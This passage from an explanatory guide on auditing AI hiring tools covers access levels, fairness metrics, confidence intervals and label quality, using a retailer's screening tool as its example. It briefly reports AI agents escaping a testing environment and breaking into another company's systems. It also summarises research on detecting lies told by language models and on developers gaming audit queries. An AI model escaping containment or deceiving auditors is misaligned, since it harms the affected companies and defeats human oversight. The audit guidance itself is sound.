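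The main cause was that data passed through several teams, each with its own tools. One participant joked that reconstructing a data set's full history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. Code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis gave contradictory descriptions of the same data, and teams often discovered this only during an audit. The engineer quoted above drew lineage diagrams only when something had gone wrong.

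An auditor can still use a diagram drawn after the event, but should treat it as a statement by the person who drew it, which is weaker evidence than a log that software produced at the time. To check the diagram, the auditor can compare it with the dates on the original files and ask two teams to describe the same step separately.

The retailer promised to delete unsuccessful applications within six months, and the auditor planned to check this by searching the live database and its backups. But participants interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that deleted records often survive in old training data and in values calculated from them. This suggests changing the retailer's criterion so that the auditor searches the training file too.

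Even long documents may not give auditors a complete record. A participant at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. Participants said that teams usually wrote such documents after the work was done and that the documents soon went out of date.

The sample was small and came mainly from the researchers' professional networks and industry events. Most participants worked for large companies, and Wang and colleagues could not check what participants said against real systems. However, the researchers chose people with some experience of compliance, so companies that pay less attention to it may well have bigger gaps.

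### Levels of access

If records are missing, the auditor can answer some questions by testing the tool. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. The examples in the last column apply them to the retailer:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the recommendations |
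| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the score behind an output | See whether a higher age lowers the score even when the recommendation stays the same |
| White-box | Everything inside the model, including its parameters, and the ability to retrain it | Find out whether the tool uses the year an applicant left school as a substitute for age |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results | Learn why the retailer chose its training data and who approved the cut-off |

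The first three rows are in order of increasing access to the model itself, while outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could inspect the whole model and still not know who labelled its training data. The documents could show who labelled every application, but an auditor who had only those couldn't check how the tool treats a new one.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them query the finished tool. Training data and development methods can point to possible problems, but two models built from the same data can behave differently. If the training file contains few applicants over 50, the auditor has a reason to test the tool on older applicants, but no proof that it rejects them. Querying the tool gives direct evidence of its behavior. It also exposes little of the tool's design, and the auditor can repeat the test after an update. However,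 the auditor can't learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully.

Casper and colleagues argue that querying an AI system is not enough on its own for a rigorous audit. A system has far more possible inputs than auditors could try, so they can easily miss rare failures. A system can also pass a simple test for discrimination even if its internal reasoning is biased.

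The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that many audits need more than the minimum access. They differ mainly on how far auditors can trust the system's answers to their queries. Cen and Alur write that these answers are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

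Outside auditors often have to rely on querying the system. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition has made AI companies more secretive about their data and models, although some, such as DeepSeek, release parts of their systems openly.

Access also limits how firmly an auditor can word a conclusion. In auditing, "assurance" means the degree of confidence a conclusion is meant to give its readers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) draws on professional standards for internal auditors, under which "reasonable" assurance requires a minimum level of access. With less access, the auditor can offer only "limited" assurance. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who never sees a model's logs or test files may still reach a conclusion about the company's committees, but not about the model.

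### What more access, data and computing power achieve

If a company refuses to open its model, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested when more queries can make up for limited access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer one audit question from the information available. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries or examples it had, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They repeated every combination 64 times.

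The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (the gap itself can range from 0 to 1). A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little need for access to the internals.

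In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different but similar-looking input. The researchers scored the probe's ability to detect this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final yes/no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large it was. Access to the model's raw score raised that result by 0.08 on average. Two of the model's three hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation) added another 0.06 and 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average probe reached only about 0.7.

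The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. On the same scale, the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it rose to 0.98. Adding more layers made almost no difference for most of the models. But the average score of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, and for some of these kinds, more access made the results worse.

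The first two results matter most for the retailer's auditor. To estimate the difference between age groups' selection rates, the auditor should negotiate for more queries before asking for the model's internals. If the auditor suspects someone is manipulating the answers, more queries won't help. The manipulation result also undercuts the guarantee in Cen and Alur, which holds only if the answers come from the system in use. The auditor can reduce this risk by running the tool in person, on the version that processes live applications.

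The numbers may not apply to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny and had only five inputs, and the lies came from an existing collection of test conversations. The charts in the paper plot the best of the 64 runs, a result a real auditor could not count on getting. The experiments also left out documents and logs, so they can't show how many queries would make up for a missing decision log. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, funded the work through grants.

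### Secrecy and privacy

Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access. A competitor could use leaked details to copy a model, and training data may contain personal information, as the retailer's job applications do. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, since researchers have used them to extract training data and imitate models. Some laws also set limits. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy act does not require a business to reveal trade secrets in its risk assessments, and that the EU's data protection law requires measures to be proportionate.

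Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. As a technical safeguard, auditors could run their tests through an interface on the company's servers, so that they can study the model without copying it. They could first develop the tests on mock versions of the model and data. As a physical safeguard, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which are both routine in financial auditing.

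Each of these measures has a weakness. Nobody has yet built an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every test, site visits are expensive, and a confidentiality agreement works only as well as it is enforced. But auditors in other industries routinely see sensitive material. Davis and colleagues cite medical devices, where a shared international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems they inspect. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because competitors try to recruit them.

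Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to refuse to hand over a copy of a model, but a poor reason to stop an auditor from examining it under supervision, especially when the tool recommends shop staff.

If the retailer deletes dates of birth from the test file to protect applicants' privacy, the auditor can no longer calculate sensitivity by age group. The retailer could instead replace names with numbers and dates of birth with the three age groups. This would protect applicants better than sharing the original file and still allow the test. The auditor could then check a few cases against the originals at the retailer's office.

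Safeguards against leaks also do not stop a company from setting the terms of the audit. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

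An auditee that selects the records can make its system look better than it is. The retailer's auditor should therefore select them, for example by drawing 200 application numbers at random from the website's own count and asking for every record on each. If the retailer can produce only 170 complete sets, the auditor should find out what the other 30 have in common before relying on the rest.

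## Checking fairness in the data and in the decisions

An auditor needs separate tests for data fairness and outcome disparity. Data fairness is how well a system's data represent the groups it affects, so the auditor compares each group's share of the data with its share of a reference population. Outcome disparity is a difference between groups in the decisions they receive or the errors the system makes about them, which the auditor measures by comparing the groups' selection rates and error rates.

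A tool can pass a fairness check on its data and fail one on its decisions, or the reverse. If the retailer's training file contains the right share of older applicants but recruiters marked most of them unsuitable, the tool will probably learn to reject older applicants. A tool trained on very few older applicants may still treat them like everyone else, provided the same features predict suitability at every age.

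### Comparing the data with a reference population

Under the retailer's criterion, the share of applicants aged 50 or over in the training data must be within 3 percentage points of their share of all applicants. Suppose the website recorded 9,000 applications in 2025, of which 1,800 (20%) came from this age group. The training file contains 6,500 applications, including 910 (14%) from people aged 50 or over. The gap is 6 points, so the retailer does not meet the criterion.

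The same counts help explain the failure. The test file holds another 1,000 applications, about 200 of them from older people. Of the 1,500 applications in neither file, about 690 (46%) came from people aged 50 or over. Somebody at the retailer probably filtered the data in a way that removed older applicants more often, for example by dropping long CVs.

The result depends on the reference population. Comparing the training data with all applicants shows whether the tool was trained on people like those it now assesses. Comparing applicants with the local workforce shows whether older people apply at all, which may have more to do with the retailer's advertising than with its tool. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand fairness in machine learning* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders) describes an employer that hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one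 of two female candidates. Both selection rates are 50%, so an auditor who looked only at those rates would miss that almost no women applied.

Auditors often use census figures as a reference. Eticas, a company that sells audits, uses them to show clients in New York how representative their hiring is (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). But a census also counts people who would never apply, such as children and many pensioners, so the auditor should narrow it to people who could do the job. The census should also date from the same period as the data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found white people over-represented in a dataset from the 1994 US census, but they compared it with the 2020 census, so part of the gap reflects a change in the population. They acknowledge the mismatch and argue that it doesn't affect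 their main point.

Matching shares are also not enough if the numbers are very small. A training file with 50 applications, 10 of them from older people, would meet the retailer's criterion exactly, but the tool would learn almost nothing from it about older applicants.

### Comparing decisions and errors

The main measures of outcome disparity need different records:

| Measure | Formula | Records needed |
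|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected applicants in a group ÷ all applicants in that group | Decisions and group membership |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group | Decisions and group membership |
| Gap in sensitivity | One group's sensitivity − another group's sensitivity | Decisions, group membership and trustworthy labels |
| Gap in false positive rates | The same subtraction, using the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool recommends | Decisions, group membership and trustworthy labels |

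New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its accompanying rules use the first two formulas. Yuan and Wang (2024) list 13 measures in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, where they call equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal sensitivity "equal opportunity".

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The rule comes from US federal guidelines on hiring, and its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review,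 the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still face claims over neutral-looking policies that harm one group more than others, because that liability does not depend on the guidelines. An auditor can therefore keep using 0.8 as a threshold if the retailer agrees, but should describe it as a convention.

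Selection rates don't depend on labels, but equal rates don't prove equal treatment, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out. A tool could select the best 40% of younger applicants and then pick 40% of older applicants by lottery. The impact ratio would be 1, but even the best older applicant would have only a 40% chance of an interview.

Comparing sensitivity across groups would reveal the lottery, although wrong labels can create a false gap or hide a real one. In the retailer's test data, sensitivity differed by 15 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups.

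The auditor should also check whether a gap comes from combining different jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of applicants for sales assistant and 20% of applicants for supervisor, whatever their age. If 160 of 200 younger applicants apply to be sales assistants but only 20 of 50 older ones do, the overall selection rates are 44% and 32%, and the impact ratio is 0.73, even though there is no gap within either job. Yuan and Wang list a measure called "conditional statistical parity", which compares groups only among people who share some legitimate characteristic. Somebody has to decide which characteristics are legitimate. If the retailer compared only applicants without career gaps, it could hide the bias the auditor is looking for.

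### How certain is an impact ratio?

Suppose that in one month the tool recommends 80 of 200 applicants under 50 and 15 of 50 applicants aged 50 or over. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. But if the tool had recommended one more older applicant, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the retailer would have passed.

A confidence interval shows how much a result like this could vary by chance. If auditors drew many random samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Here the auditor treats the month's applicants as a sample of everyone the tool might judge. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio:

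1. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288.
2. Its standard error is √(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/80 − 1/200), or 0.233. The numbers are the selected applicants and all applicants in each group.
3. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.744 and 0.168.
4. Converting these back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.48 to 1.18.

The auditor can report that the tool recommended older applicants at three-quarters of the rate for younger ones that month. If the criterion covers only that month, the tool fails it. But the auditor can't conclude whether the tool generally disadvantages older applicants, because the interval extends from 0.48 to above 1, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the tool favours them.

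With ten times the data (800 of 2,000 and 150 of 500), the ratio is still 0.75, but the interval narrows to about 0.65 to 0.87. The whole interval is below 1, so the auditor can conclude that the tool recommends older applicants less often. But the auditor still can't say that the tool would fail the four-fifths rule in the long run, because the interval includes 0.8. Showing that at these selection rates would take about 50 times the original data, or 12,500 applicants, which is more than the retailer receives in a year. Even a very narrow interval wouldn't show what causes the gap.

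Gaps in sensitivity are often even less certain, because they are calculated only from suitable applicants. The retailer's gap of 15 points is based on 160 suitable applicants under 30 and 80 aged 50 or over, and its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The auditor can say that the tool is less likely to recommend suitable older applicants than suitable younger ones, but not whether the true gap is within a limit of 10 or 20 points.

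### What poor data do to the results

These intervals assume that the auditor has complete, accurate records for a random sample. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates what happens when the data are worse.

Zaccour and colleagues built models from two real US datasets. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records on 25,835 people. The other predicted whether low-income residents of New York State had public health insurance, using records on 221,702 people. The researchers kept 30% of each dataset to audit the models for racial disparities. For the parole model they mainly compared selection rates, because arrest records reflect past racial bias and make poor labels. For the insurance model they averaged the gaps in sensitivity and in false positive rates.

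Both models showed fairly small disparities, so the researchers also created versions with large ones by reassigning most positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. They then simulated auditors with three levels of access:

- **Totals only:** the auditor sees the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group.
- **Records with predictions:** the auditor sees data on each person and either receives the model's predictions or can query the model.
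- **Records without predictions:** the auditor sees data on each person but must build a copy of the model to get predictions.

For each level, they made the data worse in various ways and repeated the audit over 100 random splits of the data. They counted how many of the estimates fell inside the 95% interval from an audit with full data.

Auditors could draw reliable conclusions from totals, even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals' privacy. They could do this under strong privacy protection with more than 5,000 records, but with 1,000 records the noise had to be about ten times weaker.

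Individual records were more fragile. The percentages below are averages over the two datasets and the two sizes of disparity:

| Problem with the data | Estimates inside the interval, records with predictions | Estimates inside the interval, records without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor receives 30% of the sample | 68% | 68% |
| Auditor receives 3% of the sample | 21% | 22% |
| 1% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
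| 20% of values missing for the disadvantaged group | 7% | 19% |

The missing values were all in the model's five most important features. Leaving out a whole feature could be just as damaging if the auditor then queried the model with incomplete records, and an auditor who doesn't know the full list of features may not notice that one is missing.

A sample can also show bias in the wrong direction, which is more worrying than an estimate outside the interval, because such an estimate can still lead to the right conclusion. When the parole model's true gap was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a disadvantage for white people instead. These figures include variation from retraining the model on different splits of the data, so an auditor testing one fixed model might be misled less often. Zaccour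 and colleagues found such reversals very unlikely for highly biased models at any of these sample sizes.

They also tested synthetic data, which are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Companies may prefer to share these because they describe no real people. In every case with a disparity, the synthetic data made it look smaller, and no more than 8% of estimates fell inside the interval. Data from PrivBayes, one of the four generators, made the model's treatment look equal no matter how biased it was.

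If the retailer offers synthetic applications to protect privacy, the auditor should ask for totals by age group instead. Totals are enough to calculate an impact ratio or a gap in sensitivity, but not to find the cause. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that auditors who use individual records need at least several hundred people in each group, and more if the data are incomplete. The retailer's test file has only about 200 applicants aged 50 or over.

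The simulations were optimistic in one respect. They assumed that the auditor always knew each person's race and had a label for everyone.

### Missing and estimated group membership

Auditors often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. The rules for New York's law require them to state how many of the people a tool assessed were of unknown sex or race. The rules give an invented example with 250 such people, in addition to 2,571 whose details were known.

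An auditor can also calculate how much the unknown cases could change the result. Suppose another 30 people, none of whom gave an age, applied to the retailer in the month when the impact ratio was 0.75, and the tool recommended 12 of them. If those 12 were all under 50 and the other 18 were all older, the older group's selection rate would be 51% of the younger group's. If the 12 were all older and the other 18 were all under 50, it would be 119%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows that 30 missing ages can affect the result as much as sampling error. People who decline to give their age may also differ from those who give it, for example because they expect discrimination.

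Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that auditors can't reliably measure disparities by estimating missing information, for example by guessing race from a surname or age from the year an applicant left school. This supports New York's ban on such estimates.

Even random mistakes distort the result. If software put 20% of each age group in the original 250 applicants into the wrong group, the "older" group would contain 40 older applicants and 40 younger ones, and its selection rate would rise from 30% to 35%. The "younger" group's rate would fall to 39%. The impact ratio would then be 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold, although the tool had not changed. Mistakes that aren't random can also exaggerate a gap. If the tool penalises early school-leaving dates and the software guesses age from the same dates, the software will miss older applicants who avoided the penalty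 by leaving the date out.

The safer option is to ask applicants for their age group on a voluntary form and keep the answers away from recruiters. For past applicants, the auditor can report the range of possible results or use test data in which the age group is known.

In the United States, official demographic data may soon be harder to find. Since 1966, the EEOC has required larger companies to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforce each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioners voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The companies' reports cover employees rather than applicants, so auditors could still calculate impact ratios without them, but they might lose a useful reference population. The categories in New York's law also come from the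 federal form.

### Small and intersecting groups

A tool may treat women and older applicants fairly on average but still disadvantage older women. New York's rules therefore require separate results for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. Combining more categories leaves fewer people in each group.

In the city's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which is 41%. It selected white men most often, at 52%, so the impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The city doesn't give an interval, but the method above produces one of about 0.44 to 1.40. An auditor can learn almost nothing from this ratio about how the tool treats women in this group in general.

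The comparison group can also be small. In another of the city's examples, the benchmark for every combined group is the 75% rate among only 16 Hispanic men. Small groups often have the highest rate by chance, which makes all the other groups look worse. Auditors can reduce this problem by also comparing each group with everyone outside it.

Under the rules, auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish its size and selection rate. Three of the 14 combined groups in the first example are that small. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want New York City to abolish the exemption because it can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders there, who may be among those most vulnerable to bias. Their objection is reasonable, but calculating a ratio from 17 people doesn't protect anyone either. An auditor could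 combine several years of data or send the tool matched test applications for the small group. If neither is possible, the auditor should report that the audit could not assess how the tool treats that group.

### Scores and cut-offs

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, New York's rules define a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

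*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can miss a disparity. The median splits applicants in half, so the measure amounts to assuming that the employer accepts 50% of them. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, two groups both have an average and median score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.

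Suppose the standard deviations are 6 and 14, and the employer interviews only people who score above 60. About 5% of the first group would get an interview, compared with 24% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.20. A cut-off of 40 would reverse the disadvantage, with 95% of the first group passing and 76% of the second.

Filippi and colleagues then examined 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with 10 models, using a cut-off of 50 out of 100. The researchers compared groups by gender and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, the result under the four-fifths rule depended on whether the researchers used the median score or the company's cut-off. In three of these, a disparity appeared only at the cut-off. With one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

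Not all of these disagreements were large; in one, the ratio moved only from 0.80 to 0.79. But the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers had expected little difference from the median. An employer that interviews only the top 10% could see larger disagreements.

As alternatives, Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or calculating the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. The average was 0.83, so it would also have missed the disparity just described. The second measure detected it, because the group reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs, but this measure tends to raise more alarms in general. If the employer uses a known cut-off, the researchers recommend testing at that cut-off. The retailer's auditor should do the same, then repeat the test at any other cut-off the retailer is considering. If recruiters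 work down a ranked list instead, the auditor needs to find out how far down they usually get.

### Why tools disagree about the same data

Free software can calculate most of these measures, but whether a system is judged fair may depend on which program the auditor uses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared several programs on a dataset often used in fairness research, which records whether people in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model to predict this and followed the demonstrations that come with two auditing tools, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas.

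These were some of the results for ethnicity:

| Tool | Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in selection rates | −0.072 | No bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Ratio of selection rates | 1.56 | Bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Gap in sensitivity | −0.012 | No bias |
| Aequitas | Ratio of selection rates | 0.64 | Failed |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false positive rates | 0.70 | Failed |
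| Aequitas | Ratio of false negative rates | 1.03 | Passed |

Some of these results only appear to disagree. The ratios 1.56 and 0.64 are the same result with the groups swapped, since 1 ÷ 1.56 is 0.64. The first two rows also come from the same pair of selection rates, about 20% and 13%. These rates differ by only 7 points, but the group with the higher rate is more than one and a half times as likely to get the favourable prediction. When few people are selected, a ratio is a stricter measure than a difference.

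The comparison isn't entirely reliable. For the same training data, Galdon Clavell and colleagues report an impact ratio of 0.37 for race under New York's method, although the formula should have given about 0.64. They don't explain the discrepancy. They also work with Eticas and present its method as the better alternative.

Yuan and Wang found a similar split when they applied their software to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They allowed a difference of up to 20 percentage points between Black defendants and others on each measure. COMPAS failed on selection rates (a difference of 26 points) and sensitivity (23 points). It passed on overall accuracy (2 points) and on the share of flagged defendants who reoffended (6 points).

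COMPAS also passed the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 1.81, but this is misleading because the people it "selects" are those it flags as likely to reoffend. The ratio means that it flagged Black defendants almost twice as often. Before calculating an impact ratio, the auditor should check that being selected is good for the person. If it isn't, the auditor can count the people who were not flagged instead.

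Yuan and Wang's limit of 20 percentage points is also generous. A hiring tool with selection rates of 40% and 21% would pass, even though its impact ratio is only 0.53. They note that there is no formal guidance on the limit and that they took theirs from the four-fifths rule.

### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS got mixed results because no useful tool can satisfy every fairness measure exactly when groups differ in the share of their members who have a positive label.

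Suppose recruiters marked 50 of 100 younger applicants as suitable but only 30 of 100 older ones. The tool makes errors at the same rate for both groups:

| | Under 50 | 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Recommended applicants who are suitable | 40 of 45 (89%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

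The tool has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for younger and older applicants, but its impact ratio is 0.69. Older applicants it recommends are also more likely to be unsuitable than younger ones it recommends. The retailer could equalise the selection rates by recommending 14 more older applicants. Only six suitable ones are left, so at least eight of the 14 would be unsuitable, and the false positive rate for older applicants would rise to at least 21%. Even a tool that made no mistakes would recommend 50 younger applicants and 30 older ones, giving an impact ratio of 0.60.

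The general rule follows from the formula for a group's selection rate, *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the share of the group labelled suitable, *S* is the sensitivity and *F* is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same *S* and *F*, their selection rates differ by the difference in *p* multiplied by (*S* − *F*). This is zero only if the groups have the same *p* or if *S* equals *F*. If *S* equals *F*, the tool is useless because it recommends suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate.

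In the census data, the share of people with the favourable label differed by 19 percentage points between men and women. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that any model built from these data would fail at least one fairness test. With smaller differences, a tool may still pass every test if the thresholds are loose enough. The conflict between tests doesn't explain a failure when the groups have similar shares of favourable labels. In the retailer's test file, recruiters marked about 40% of applicants as suitable both above and below the age of 50, so the 15-point gap in sensitivity needs another explanation.

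An auditor therefore has to choose a main measure and justify it. Sensitivity makes sense if the labels are trustworthy and the main harm is that suitable people miss out. If the labels may reflect discrimination, selection rates are a better choice, which is why Zaccour and colleagues used them for the parole model. The retailer should settle on both the measure and the threshold before anyone sees the results.

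In the report, auditors should state the result for the chosen measure, name any measures that give the opposite result, and include the counts for each group so that readers can calculate other measures themselves. They should not call the tool "fair" or "unfair" without saying in what sense. For the tool in the table, an auditor could write: "The tool recommends 80% of suitable applicants in both age groups. It recommends older applicants 0.69 times as often as younger ones, because recruiters marked fewer of them as suitable. We have not established whether the recruiters were right."

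## Checking the quality of labels

The retailer's "suitable" and "unsuitable" labels can be wrong in two ways. A label error occurs when the recorded label differs from the one the retailer's rules require, for example because a recruiter misread an application or clicked the wrong button. The labels can also lack validity if the rules use the wrong criterion, even when every recruiter follows them. For example, if the retailer told recruiters to choose people who would fit in with the current staff, the labels could be free of errors and still be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

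A second recruiter who rereads the applications can find label errors, but will repeat any fault in the labelling rules. To check validity, the auditor needs a separate measure of what the label is meant to represent. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a paper on the statistics of human labelling, cites earlier research that traces many fairness failures to a mismatch between a concept such as "merit" and the stand-in used for it.

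### Labels that record the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. A large American hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for extra help, such as care from dedicated nurses. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

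The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs, so cost was the label. The algorithm looked fair when measured against that label, because Black patients with the median score went on to have average medical costs of $5,147 a year, close to the $4,995 for white patients with the same score.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, so a tool that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate their needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in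 health, Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew which label the developer had chosen, and could link each score to diagnoses, laboratory tests and insurance claims. An auditor with only the scores and the costs would have passed the algorithm. Checking predictive performance would not have helped much either, because the new versions that the researchers trained on different labels all predicted costs and illness reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions.

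The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose. If Black patients receive less care, they may have more undiagnosed illness, which would make the true gap larger.

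Obermeyer and colleagues warn that hiring algorithms often predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect bias. The retailer's auditor should therefore compare the "suitable" label with something recruiters didn't decide, such as results on a short practical test. The auditor could also use later job performance, although the retailer knows it only for people it hired.

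### How label errors create or hide a gap

Even a valid label can mislead an auditor if recruiters apply it less accurately to one group. Take two groups, each with 200 suitable and 800 unsuitable applicants. In both groups the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Now suppose recruiters mislabelled 80 of the unsuitable applicants in group B as suitable, and that these errors had nothing to do with the tool's output:

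| | Group A | Group B, correct labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled suitable | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| Of these, recommended | 160 | 160 | 168 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The tool correctly turned down 72 of the 80 mislabelled applicants and recommended the other eight. According to the recorded labels, those 72 correct decisions are false negatives. Measured sensitivity in group B is therefore (160 + 8) ÷ (200 + 80), or 60%, and the auditor sees a gap of 20 percentage points that does not exist.

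A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the labels. The interval here runs from about 12 to 28 points, and with ten times as many applicants it would narrow around the same wrong number. The equal selection rates, which don't depend on labels, should make the auditor suspicious, and so should the higher share of applicants labelled suitable in group B (28% against 20%). But either could have an innocent explanation.

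Label errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the tool recommends 120 of 200 suitable older applicants, a sensitivity of 60%. If recruiters wrongly marked 50 of the other 80 as unsuitable, the auditor would count 120 recommendations among 150 suitable applicants and report 80%. This is a serious risk when the tool was trained on the same recruiters' decisions and repeats their mistakes. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if label errors systematically affect one group more, a tool that looks fair on the recorded labels has unequal true error rates.

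In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) came across a false gap in practice. They tested whether speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft worked equally well for rural and urban speakers in India. They recorded 112 high school and college students who spoke English as a second language, and hired freelancers to transcribe the recordings. These transcripts were the labels. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

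Measured against the raw human transcripts, the software seemed to work much worse for rural students. The gap disappeared after the research team revised the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing changes to the students' grammar and phrasing, then restoring missing filler words and half-finished words. Rural students in the sample had made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who came from cities, had corrected them despite instructions not to. The software had transcribed the students faithfully, so each of the transcribers' corrections counted as an error by the software.

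The sample was small, and Mishra and Gorana don't say whether the team knew which students were rural when it corrected the transcripts. But they could identify the changes that caused the gap, which makes the result more convincing than the sample size alone would.

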